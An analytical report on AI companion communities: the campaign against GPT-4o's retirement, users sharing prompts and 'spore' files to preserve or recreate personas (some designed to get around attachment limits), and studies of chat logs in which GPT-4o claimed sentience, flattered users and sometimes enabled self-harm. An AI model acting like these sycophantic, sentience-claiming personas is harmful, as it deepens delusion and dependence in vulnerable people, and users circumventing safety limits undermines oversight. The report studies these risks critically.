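When a company updates a model, a companion's manner can change overnight, and members describe this as rejection or bereavement. They teach one another to save important conversations, have the chatbot describe its own style, and paste that description into the settings if the style drifts. A person working alone might never have thought of these methods. One member said that saved diaries and a daily ritual had carried a companion from GPT-4o to GPT-5 without the "cold reset" that others felt.

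Such advice probably spares some people distress, but it can also prolong a harmful attachment. Chang and colleagues see the same trade-off in giving chatbots better memory, which could make relationships more stable but also increase dependence. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found members sharing instructions and files designed to get around limits on emotional attachment. The group can therefore undo limits that a company adds to protect users, much as jailbreak forums fix prompts that have been blocked. These workarounds are the clearest risk the community creates, although nobody has measured how often they succeed or whether people who use them come to harm. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes how attachment to particular models also led users to campaign against the withdrawal of GPT-4o.

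The group probably helps its members most by sheltering them from ridicule. Strangers send members messages calling them insane, and one member found the forum through a hateful post about it elsewhere. Members argue that bullying isolated people will not make them less isolated, which seems right. But this shelter can also cut them off from useful disagreement. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* had come to prefer private or invitation-only groups because public ones attracted harassment. Outsiders can't easily see what happens in those groups, including whether anyone urges a member in crisis to get help.

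The forum has rules that may reduce some risks. It excludes minors and requires posts to be at least 95% human-written, except in designated threads. Unlike groups that spread personas said to be conscious, it also bans discussion of whether AI is conscious. The moderators said they banned the topic because it derails the forum. The ban might also protect members from delusions, but the MIT study did not compare the forum with one that has no such ban.

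### Does joining a group deepen dependence?

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined everything that 3,451 Replika users wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in a Replika forum. It identified these users by phrases they had written, such as "my Replika". For comparison, it examined the same material from people who posted in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, in forums about voice assistants, or in general forums about films and cute animals.

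The researchers matched Replika users with people who had written in similar ways and about as often before the starting date, which left 1,984 Replika users. They used software trained on forums about loneliness, depression and suicide to look for similar language in the posts. Signs of loneliness were 63% to 106% higher among Replika users than in the three matched groups, and signs of suicidal thinking were 28% to 52% higher. The researchers also compared how much each group had changed since the previous year. The rises were larger among Replika users, but the differences were small, at most about 1.4 percentage points.

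These results are worrying, but they don't show that the forum caused the change, or even that Replika did. The study starts from each person's first post in a Replika forum, and many people had probably used the app for some time by then, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the group. A bereavement or breakup could also have led someone to write about loneliness and join the forum at the same time, and matching people on their earlier posts would not remove a cause that arose later.

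Another weakness of the measure is that Yuan and colleagues counted what people wrote, and a companion forum gives people a place to write about loneliness. Someone who had been lonely for years could write about it more after joining without feeling any worse. The comparison with ChatGPT forums doesn't solve this, because people use those forums mainly to discuss software.

The researchers also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots, who described emotional support and practice in talking to people, but also over-reliance and withdrawal. One woman became curious about the chatbots after friends told her about using Replika. So other users can help start a relationship with a chatbot as well as sustain one, though in her case they were friends, not strangers on a forum.

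Researchers could test whether joining a group deepens dependence by following people who use the same chatbot for similar amounts of time and comparing those who join with those who don't. Inviting a randomly chosen half of new users to join would be a stronger test, because people who seek out such a group may already be more attached. Either way, researchers would need to ask users directly, including those who later leave the group, about their dependence and their relationships with other people.

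## Users who resist the withdrawal of a model

A company that hosts a chatbot can stop offering a model at any time. This is an important safety control because testing before release doesn't find every fault, and the company can withdraw the model from everyone at once if it later discovers a serious one. Developers of open-weight models cannot do this. But withdrawing a model may hurt people who rely on it, and they may join together to get it back.

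Users can suffer when a model is withdrawn, and each would miss it even without knowing any other user. The community creates a separate risk when its members organise to pressure the company into keeping the model. This pressure could lead the company to keep a model that it has safety reasons to withdraw, or to hesitate before withdrawing the next one.

### Replika and Soulmate

In 2023 Replika's developer abruptly removed erotic role-play from the companion app. Ciriello and colleagues found that users equated the change with their companion's death, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Users felt grief and betrayal. The dispute was partly about whether users or the company should control what a companion could do.

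A Harvard Business School study helps explain the strength of these feelings. According to the summary in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), Replika users were more satisfied with their relationship with the app than with most of their human relationships, including close friendships. Only close family ranked higher. About 37% described Replika as a partner.

Soulmate, another companion app, shut down completely. Banks (2024) found that users described the shutdown as a deletion, a departure or a death. Those who thought their companion could be moved to another service tried to recreate it there, while those who thought it could exist only in the app mourned it as permanently dead.

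Ciriello and colleagues published their study in January 2024, four months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so OpenAI could have listed distress over a withdrawn model as a hazard. Its system card discussed emotional reliance on GPT-4o, but not how withdrawing the model would affect attached users. However, the earlier cases were a less obvious guide to a protest about a general assistant, where the service continues and only one of its models is withdrawn.

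### GPT-4o from release to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculated from OpenAI's release records that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. During that time OpenAI made one mild withdrawal, when it reversed an April 2025 update that had made the model too flattering.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. At the launch event, OpenAI staff had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Within hours, users were posting petitions and pleas, many on X under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

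Others complained during Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Altman soon agreed to let ChatGPT Plus subscribers continue choosing GPT-4o, and said OpenAI would monitor its usage before deciding how long to keep it. The model returned for paying users within days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports that Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement.

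The next dispute was about a less visible change. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer working out a reply. Late that month, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering them.

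Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on 27 September that OpenAI was testing a safety system that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He added that each switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Emotional topics include much more than acute distress, and someone who treated GPT-4o as a partner might raise them in almost every conversation. In a new petition, users asked OpenAI to stop passing off other models as GPT-4o.

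On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some paying users preferred its warmth and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models. The company had since adjusted the personality of its newer models and added settings for tone. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

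Petitioners disputed that figure. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, and paying users had to keep switching back to it because ChatGPT kept moving them to GPT-5. The figure therefore probably understates how popular the model was among people who could choose it, though even a share several times larger would have been a small minority.

OpenAI gave no safety reason for the retirement, although Wu notes that in August 2025 the company had listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

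GPT-4o remained available to some users after February. Business and education customers could use it inside customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. On 17 February, OpenAI removed the API version that matched ChatGPT's but kept older ones. It scheduled the first of those, from May 2024, to end on 23 October.

The last two dated versions will shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced that date three months ahead, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the shorter notice in its list of retirements.

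### The campaign since the retirement

The largest petition began in April 2025, before the first removal, and passed 20,000 signatures in the rush after the January announcement. It gained fewer than 4,000 more by 11 October 2026, when it had 23,930. On 28 February about 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with hundreds of paper cranes and messages about how GPT-4o had helped users in their daily lives.

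As the chance of getting the model back shrank, campaigners began to ask for less. A 2 February petition asked OpenAI to publish the weights for non-commercial research, but had only 472 signatures in October. In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version under a permissive licence. If OpenAI was still undecided, the coalition asked it to at least promise not to delete that version. On 7 October a long-standing supporter proposed a general policy for archiving retired models, under which OpenAI would publish the finished weights but keep its training data and methods. 量子位 reports that OpenAI has not responded.

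The coalition argued that publishing the weights would be safe because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy in the model's system card. Those ratings don't cover emotional reliance, the main danger people associate with GPT-4o. If the weights were public, anyone could run the model without the system that moves people in distress to a different model, and volunteers could make more flattering or more romantic versions.

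If a company stores a retired model's weights privately, it can bring the model back later and can still refuse access if the model turns out to be harmful. Storage alone doesn't help users who want to keep talking to the model now. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their answers. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it let paying users keep using the model.

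### What campaigners wrote in August 2025

Lai collected 1,482 English posts, including replies, that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read them all. About 13% showed that the writer depended on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% showed attachment to it as a companion. Both figures include the 6.3% of posts that showed both.

People in the first group had spent time learning how the model behaved and built their work around it. One, who ran a creative business, called its sudden loss a huge blow. Members of the second group often believed their companion could exist only in GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Someone who believes this cannot move the companion to a rival service and can only try to persuade OpenAI. Lai suggests this is why few posts discussed leaving. More than a third of the replies in the collection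 were to Altman.

The 27% figure depends on which posts the researchers chose to count. Their most common label, for posts that treated the chatbot as more than a tool, applied to 33% of posts. More than half received none of the ten labels for dependence or attachment.

Lai also tested whether people who complained of losing their choice of model were more likely to write about rights. A program searched posts for words suggesting lost choice, words about users' rights, and words about grief or friendship. Words about rights appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others. Words about grief or friendship were not clearly more common in the posts that mentioned lost choice.

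The difference was greatest in 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced", 16 of which also mentioned rights. Another 41 posts described lost choice explicitly but less forcefully, and these mentioned rights no more often than posts in general. The pattern therefore depends heavily on 16 posts. The word lists also missed more than five in six of the posts in which the human readers had found a complaint about lost choice, so many of those posts were counted in the comparison group.

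The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them. One person's favourite phrases could therefore noticeably affect the results. The study also cannot show that the loss of choice caused the protest, since people who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to describe a change as forced. Lai acknowledges that people may exaggerate their grief or anger for a public audience.

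### Eight months of posts

Wu's collection is much larger and continues past the retirement. It contains 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, all with the same hashtag, from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked in August and reached a higher peak around the retirement in February. Wu used the language model GPT-4o mini to sort the posts, and 57,419 were clear enough to analyse.

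The most common themes were OpenAI's handling of the dispute (15.3% of these posts) and people's experiences with the model (14.9%). Another 10.9% dealt with the campaign, for example by circulating petitions. Only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them, which agrees with Lai's finding that few people discussed leaving. The program could not assign a main theme to 22.8% of the posts.

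About 40% of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for thinking the changes unjustified. The most common reason was trust or an emotional bond, which appeared in 36.7% of these posts. The model's style or the quality of its answers appeared in 30.6%, users' rights in 29.3%, and the claim that no other model was an adequate replacement in 28.2%. A post could count under two reasons.

Almost half of the posts, 27,560, made a demand. The table shows the main ones, and a post could make up to three.

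| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself, respond or take responsibility | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| Stop or undo interference with the model's behaviour | 20.8% |
| Let users control which model they use | 19.8% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | 12.9% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12.2% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 11.6% |
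| Preserve the model for the long term or let people run it themselves | 3.5% |
| Pay compensation or offer another remedy | 1.1% |

The third row matters most for safety. Wu's definition of interference includes switching users to other models, crisis-style replies, warnings that users considered unnecessary, and limits meant to discourage attachment. In some of the 5,746 posts in this row, users therefore objected to measures that OpenAI had introduced to protect people. The category also covers complaints about reduced creativity and ordinary conversational quality, so it doesn't show how many campaigners opposed safety measures as such.

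These percentages are provisional because Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons but not of themes or demands. On a sample of 200 posts, five language models and one human reader agreed moderately well on the reasons. Wu also analysed a campaign about GPT-4o with a smaller model from the same family, which is odd but less of a problem than the missing checks.

Wu argues from the users' side and concludes that companies should give users a formal role in decisions about retiring models. The posts show what campaigners wanted but not how many ordinary users agreed, because people who liked GPT-5 or didn't care had little reason to use the hashtag. The average account posted almost ten times, so the campaign was much smaller than the number of posts suggests.

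### Were the newer models less empathetic?

Many campaigners said that newer models were cold and lacked GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. Each conversation had ten user messages, and they ran it five times with each of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies on scales from 1 to 10.

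| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but gave riskier advice. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for safe advice while GPT-4o scored 9.68.

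Averages over whole conversations hid GPT-4o's worst failures. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, and the model failed to recognise the danger in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. In another script, a lonely retired person gradually becomes dependent on the chatbot. GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's hardly changed.

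Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more in quality. This explanation is weak because GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's and less than those of o4-mini, which nobody campaigned to save. They reply that few people had used o4-mini for personal conversations. That may be true, but their experiment did not test what users remember.

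The test doesn't settle whether campaigners were wrong. Keeman's own company makes the automated judge, and no human experts checked its scores. Most empathy scores were near the top of the scale, where differences are hard to detect. "Warmth" can also mean humour, rhythm or shared history. A ten-message script with an imaginary stranger can't measure what two years of conversation were like.

The study also tested slightly different models from the ones in dispute. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and the researchers used the API, whose dated versions of GPT-4o don't include the later ones people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI accepted that some users preferred GPT-4o's style. The study's safety result is more useful. If the scores are roughly right, the campaign wanted to bring back a model that was more cautious with advice but more likely to miss a person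 in danger.

### The removal of AI companions in China

On 15 July 2026, at least two major chatbot platforms in China removed many humanlike characters that users had created, 姜 (2026) reports in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"). The government's interim measures on humanlike AI services took effect that day. They forbid services from flattering users excessively, encouraging emotional dependence that damages users' real relationships, or offering virtual partners or relatives to minors.

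The platforms removed adults' companions too, which goes further than the ban on partners for minors. They may have found it easier to remove the whole feature than to judge which characters encouraged dependence, but they have not commented publicly. One graduate student saw the notice on 3 July, 12 days before the shutdown. Another woman, who was dealing with a death in the family, found out three days after the shutdown, when she opened the app for comfort.

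Users responded in some of the same ways as users of GPT-4o. They filed nearly a thousand complaints on consumer websites, gave the platforms' replacement products bad reviews, and repeated unverified rumours about lawsuits and a possible return. Many insisted that they were not emotionally dependent and were defending their "digital intellectual property". 姜, who spoke to more than ten users, thinks they said this partly to win wider support and partly out of shame. One woman's mother had called her deluded after learning of the relationship.

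Unlike most GPT-4o campaigners, many of these users tried to take their companions elsewhere. The platforms let them take screenshots or select messages one at a time to transfer to another app. One woman paid to export 35,000 messages, condensed them into a few thousand characters of essential memories, and connected a model to a role-play program. The new version no longer tracked the time or reminded her to go to bed, but she was happy to have it back. Others loaded their records into programs on their own computers.

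Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, published a free export tool three days before the shutdown. More than 200 people saved the instructions, and dozens left comments, some celebrating a companion's return. In this case the group's contribution was technical. One person solved the export problem for people who could not have written the tool themselves.

Not everyone could or wanted to move. The graduate student had talked to her companion for 673 days, but she could not transfer the conversations because another user had created the character. She rebuilt its personality by hand, but its answers were incoherent. A restaurant owner chose to say goodbye, as did others who thought a companion would no longer be the same after a move, even with its data and memories intact. The withdrawal ended some relationships, but the users most determined to continue may have moved to places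 where the new rules are harder to enforce. A program on a home computer has no age check unless its user installs one, and no company can monitor the conversations for signs of crisis.

Making it easier to export a companion reduces the pain of losing it but makes the withdrawal less effective. Lai recommends archives and ways to carry parts of a relationship to another model. These measures seem reasonable when a company retires a model to save money, but are riskier when the company withdraws it because of the relationships users have with it.

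### A weakened safety control, or a fair complaint?

The campaign for GPT-4o is itself a safety concern, according to a researcher whom Keeman and Keeman cite. A company trains a model to please people, and some of them become attached to it and resist when the company wants to withdraw it. This can happen even if the model has no wish to survive. If so, the hardest models to withdraw are those that are harmful because they are too agreeable, since users defend them for the same quality. Few people would campaign to keep a model whose main fault was helping to build weapons.

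The events of August 2025 partly support this concern. Because of the protest, paying users had GPT-4o for another 190 days, and some people in crisis may have received worse help than a newer model would have given. Families began suing OpenAI that August, and seven further lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. These allegations don't establish that the extra 190 days caused any of the harm. Also in November, an OpenAI employee called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" on X and hoped it would die soon, then deleted the post.

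But OpenAI never publicly described either withdrawal as a safety measure. It kept selling GPT-4o through the API after removing it from ChatGPT, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had thought the model too dangerous to use. When it did retire the model from ChatGPT, the largest wave of posts did not change the date. So the case shows that users can reverse a product decision, but not that they can make a company keep a model it has publicly called unsafe.

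The protest against switching is better evidence that users resist safety measures, because OpenAI had said it was switching models to protect people. The protest doesn't seem to have succeeded, since petitioners were still complaining about automatic switching in February 2026.

The complaint about notice is strong, even if some of the people making it were unhealthily attached. In August 2025 users had no time to finish a project or save what they needed. Software companies usually mark a feature for removal and tell people about alternatives before they remove it, and studies that Wu cites recommend doing so. After Altman promised plenty of notice, OpenAI gave only 15 days. It gave more notice for later retirements from ChatGPT, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for its reasoning model o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

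Some customers also had more protection than others. Businesses kept GPT-4o in their customised chatbots for seven weeks after ordinary subscribers lost it, and some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running. Individual subscribers have no comparable option. This difference doesn't give them a right to keep one model forever, but it makes their anger about losing the choice easier to understand.

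The evidence therefore fits the complaint about notice and choice better than the claim that users disabled a safety control. Users could still obstruct a necessary withdrawal in the future if a company found serious harm and they didn't believe it. OpenAI made such disbelief more likely by removing GPT-4o without warning, restoring it within days and then justifying its retirement mainly by low use. If it later withdraws a popular model for safety, users who remember this may suspect that it is really trying to save money.

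Longer notice would help with routine retirements, but it would be dangerous if a model were encouraging self-harm, because people would keep using it until the deadline. OpenAI's API policy allows faster withdrawal for safety reasons. A similar public rule for ChatGPT would work best if the company also said with each withdrawal whether it was using the exception, and published enough of its evidence for users to judge the claim.

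## Groups that spread AI personas said to be conscious

Some of GPT-4o's defenders believed they were protecting a conscious being. From about April 2025, many users reported that a persona, a stable character that a chatbot takes on, had "awakened" in their chats. They founded forums for these personas, posted their writings and shared texts meant to call up similar personas in other people's chats. The software engineer Adele Lopez described this in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay on the discussion site LessWrong.

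Lopez called the characters "Spiral Personas" because their writings repeatedly mention spirals, which represent AI unity and self-awareness, among other things. The loose set of beliefs around them became known as Spiralism. Many users treated the persona as a lover, and others as a friend or brother. Most users did not develop psychosis, but Lopez judged that most of the personas harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. Lopez reported effects that ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one.

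### From a chat to a post to a new user

In Lopez's typical case, someone with an ordinary Reddit account talked to GPT-4o a great deal in April 2025 and came to believe that an entity had emerged. In May the user introduced it on several forums about AI sentience, with a long manifesto the chatbot had written about its own existence. The user then posted less and less about older interests. By June or July the chatbot was writing almost everything the account posted.

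Users also pasted other people's posts into their own chatbots and copied back the replies, so two chatbots could converse through their users. One user joked that they had become "copy and paste bots".

Moderators of general forums soon removed such posts, so users often started their own subreddits, Discord servers or websites. There they shared seed prompts, short texts that produce a particular kind of persona. They also shared "spores", longer files that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it in a new chat or in another company's model. Someone who reads a post and pastes the seed into a chatbot may get a similar persona, write about it and pass the seed to the next reader. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time.

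Some exchanges were in base64, a standard encoding that turns data into letters and digits people can't read at a glance. Lopez decoded one and found rules against violence, a posting schedule for several websites, and a list of roles for recruits. The users who pasted these messages presumably no longer knew what they contained.

It is unclear how often the whole cycle took place. In September 2025, Lopez described founding a project, such as a forum or a campaign for AI rights, as a very consistent development. In *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update for the organisation CivAI, she estimated that this happened in about 30% of cases. She also wrote that personas usually appeared without a seed prompt, whereas the few full transcripts she had found earlier often began with one.

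The second correction matters more for deciding whether this is a community hazard. If most personas appeared unprompted, most of these users would have encountered one even if they had never read a forum. The group would then have contributed mainly later, by teaching members how to keep a persona, move it to another model and find it an audience.

### Three updates in five weeks

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but Lopez found almost no cases that fit the pattern before January 2025. She found a few over the next three months and a sudden rise at the start of April. OpenAI changed ChatGPT three times around then.

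| Date in 2025 | Change | Fit with the rise in early April |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | New version of GPT-4o | Just before it |
| 10 April | ChatGPT can draw on past chats | Shortly after it began |
| 24–25 April | A more flattering version, which OpenAI soon withdrew | About three weeks too late |

Many people blamed the flattering version, but Lopez thought the dates made the March update a more likely cause. Users credited the memory feature, which would help a persona seem continuous across chats. That feature came too late to have started the rise, unless OpenAI had tested it widely before release, which Lopez doubted.

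OpenAI had given little hint that the March update might affect people in this way. According to *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), the new version felt more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative", was better at coding and used fewer emojis. Willison (2025) complained on the day of the release that the notes amounted to a single tweet.

The dates are suggestive, but growth by copying could produce a similar curve. If ten people post about awakened personas in early January and the number doubles every two weeks, there will be 640 by early April, after six doublings. Someone reading Reddit would see a few posts at first and then a surge, even though the growth rate had never changed.

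There is better evidence that the model mattered. Lopez found users who were upset that others had "stolen" their insights, which suggests that many had reached the same themes separately. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using messages that suggested disordered or conspiratorial thinking. None of the conversations involved a forum. A research assistant noted that in one, GPT-4o claimed consciousness and told the user to "stay with me". Notes on GPT-5 mostly describe it as avoiding such claims, though in one reply it both redirected the user and reinforced the delusion. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also reports large differences between the ChatGPT interface and the API, so a developer who tests only through the API may miss what ordinary users see.

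### What OpenAI's tests missed in April

OpenAI finished releasing the flattering version on Friday 25 April, changed its instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides complimenting users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Sycophancy is the usual term for this tendency to agree with users and please them.

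OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and adjusting the models to favour the kinds that score well. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, the main score gives an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. The honest reply wins on the main score alone, but averaging the two scores puts the flattering reply ahead, 7 to 6. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

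Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The tests it required before a release did not include one for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of that process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

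OpenAI had predicted sycophancy, although it wrote that it "can't predict every issue". Its guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. In Lane and Maxfield's terms, this was uncertainty about truth, and a test could have reduced it.

A test for sycophancy would still have missed much of what Lopez described, because a trial that measures each user's satisfaction can't show what users do together. A person delighted by an awakened persona would probably press thumbs-up, then post the persona's manifesto somewhere OpenAI's figures don't cover. The rollback also probably didn't remove the most likely cause, since OpenAI presumably restored the March version.

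OpenAI did not cover groups of users in GPT-4o's system card, although it had some reason to consider them. The Conversation's *Gods in the machine*, online by July 2024, predicted that chatbots would inspire sects and warned that followers might treat a chatbot's statements as calls to dangerous action. Six weeks before the March update, Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) described an AI-generated religion with human devotees and its own cryptocurrency. Users of jailbreak forums were already sharing prompts. An analyst could therefore have foreseen a group that spread a chatbot's beliefs, though probably not one that carried personas from one company's model to another's.

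### What a search of Reddit can't establish

Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, and avoided using AI in case it corrupted the results. Reading by hand was a good way to find a pattern that nobody had described, because someone has to specify what an automated search looks for. But her method can't show how common the pattern is, since she looked for accounts that fit it and had no count of the users whose accounts didn't.

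TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports an estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, across Reddit, Discord and other sites. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, so this would be one case for every 50,000 users. The true number could be much higher, because people who kept a persona to themselves would not have been counted. It could also be lower if some people ran several accounts.

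Lopez listed heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors that a user would meet such a persona. She based this on what people chose to mention online. She didn't know how many GPT-4o users interested in mysticism never met such a persona, so she couldn't show that they are at greater risk. She also rarely saw the chats themselves, so she could seldom tell whether the chatbot or the user brought up consciousness first.

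The decline is equally hard to interpret. About half of the accounts Lopez tracked stopped posting this material after August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from most users. TechRepublic, citing The Verge, reports another sharp drop after the model's retirement in February 2026. Because both drops followed a withdrawal, they are fairly good evidence that GPT-4o sustained the activity. Yet Lopez still counted about half of her original accounts as active and devoted to the subject in August 2026, so withdrawing the model didn't end it. Spores are meant to let users revive their personas elsewhere, and some of these users had presumably done so.

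### Chat logs from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat logs, which Lopez mostly couldn't see. The logs contained 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A language model read every message and marked which of 28 descriptions applied, such as "the user expresses isolation". Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

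Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and did so in 18 of the 19 logs. It attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages. About half of the logs had AI sentience as a main theme, and about half had made-up science, such as faster-than-light travel.

Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also continued longer after claims of sentience. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. This doesn't show that declarations of love kept people talking, because someone already absorbed in a relationship is likely both to declare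 love and to stay for hours.

In one of the worst cases, a participant came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, spoke of killing the company's employees, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Moore and colleagues checked by hand the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of them, and encouraged or enabled self-harm after 9.9%.

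These percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general, because the researchers sought out people who had suffered harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The automated labels are also rough. The language model agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of 560 sampled judgements, and two researchers who reviewed the 133 messages it had marked as violent thoughts confirmed only 82. The paper gives the number of participants who expressed romantic interest as 19 in one passage and 15 in another.

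The study examined chats, so it can't show what effect a group has. None of the 28 descriptions records whether a user had read a forum or copied a seed prompt. One participant asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept revising it. This is much like making a spore, but the user may have invented the method alone or learned it from others.

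*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a chatbot that tends to agree with its user can make that user confident of something false, without anyone else involved. This can happen even if the user is perfectly rational and revises each belief in proportion to the evidence.

In a simplified example, a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her chatbot is conscious, or odds of 1 to 9. She assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to give a reply supporting this idea if it is conscious, so each such reply doubles the odds. After five of them, the odds are 32 to 9, or a 78% chance. But if the chatbot would have agreed with her whether or not it was conscious, the replies are not evidence, and her estimate should have stayed at 10%.

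A forum could make this error worse. Ten strangers who report that their chatbots awakened and described the same spiral may all have been using the same model, with the same tendencies, yet they look like independent witnesses. This is probably the most important way a group could strengthen a delusion, although neither Lopez nor Moore and colleagues measured it.

### Why people spread the personas

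Lopez compares the personas to parasites, which can harm their hosts without planning to. Similarly, a persona that leads users to post seeds will become more common whether or not anything intends it. She considers this the most likely explanation, but takes seriously the possibilities that the personas are something like friends with reasonable wishes, or that some are deliberately working towards a takeover.

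A commenter on Lopez's post objected that she had described the texts closely but said little about what their readers believed. The commenter compared this to explaining Christians as people infected by an unusual kind of writing, without mentioning that they think it is true. People who believe that a sentient being is trapped and asking for help have an obvious reason to post its message, which the commenter called misguided altruism. Lopez replied that altruism and curiosity did explain much of the behaviour, but that many users were also excited to feel special, and that a host's good intentions don't make a parasite harmless. Another commenter thought that users often felt self-important before they met the chatbot, which only reinforced the feeling.

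The altruism explanation better accounts for why people would do so much work for a persona, but the parasite comparison could be more useful for prediction. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, tries to make the comparison testable by treating the idea that spreads as the parasite and the persona as a symptom. On this view, even a sincerely kind persona could be part of a harmful pattern. The essay predicts that personas that depend on a long private relationship will become less harmful, since a user in hospital can't keep chatting, while those that spread through public posts can do more harm and still spread. It also predicts that distinct varieties will appear for different websites and audiences.

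According to the essay, it would count against strong selection if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026. By August 2026, TechRepublic was describing fewer posts and the same spiral themes. The essay's prediction that varieties would appear therefore has little support so far, though it came with the caveat that they would take longer to appear if the number of users stayed small.

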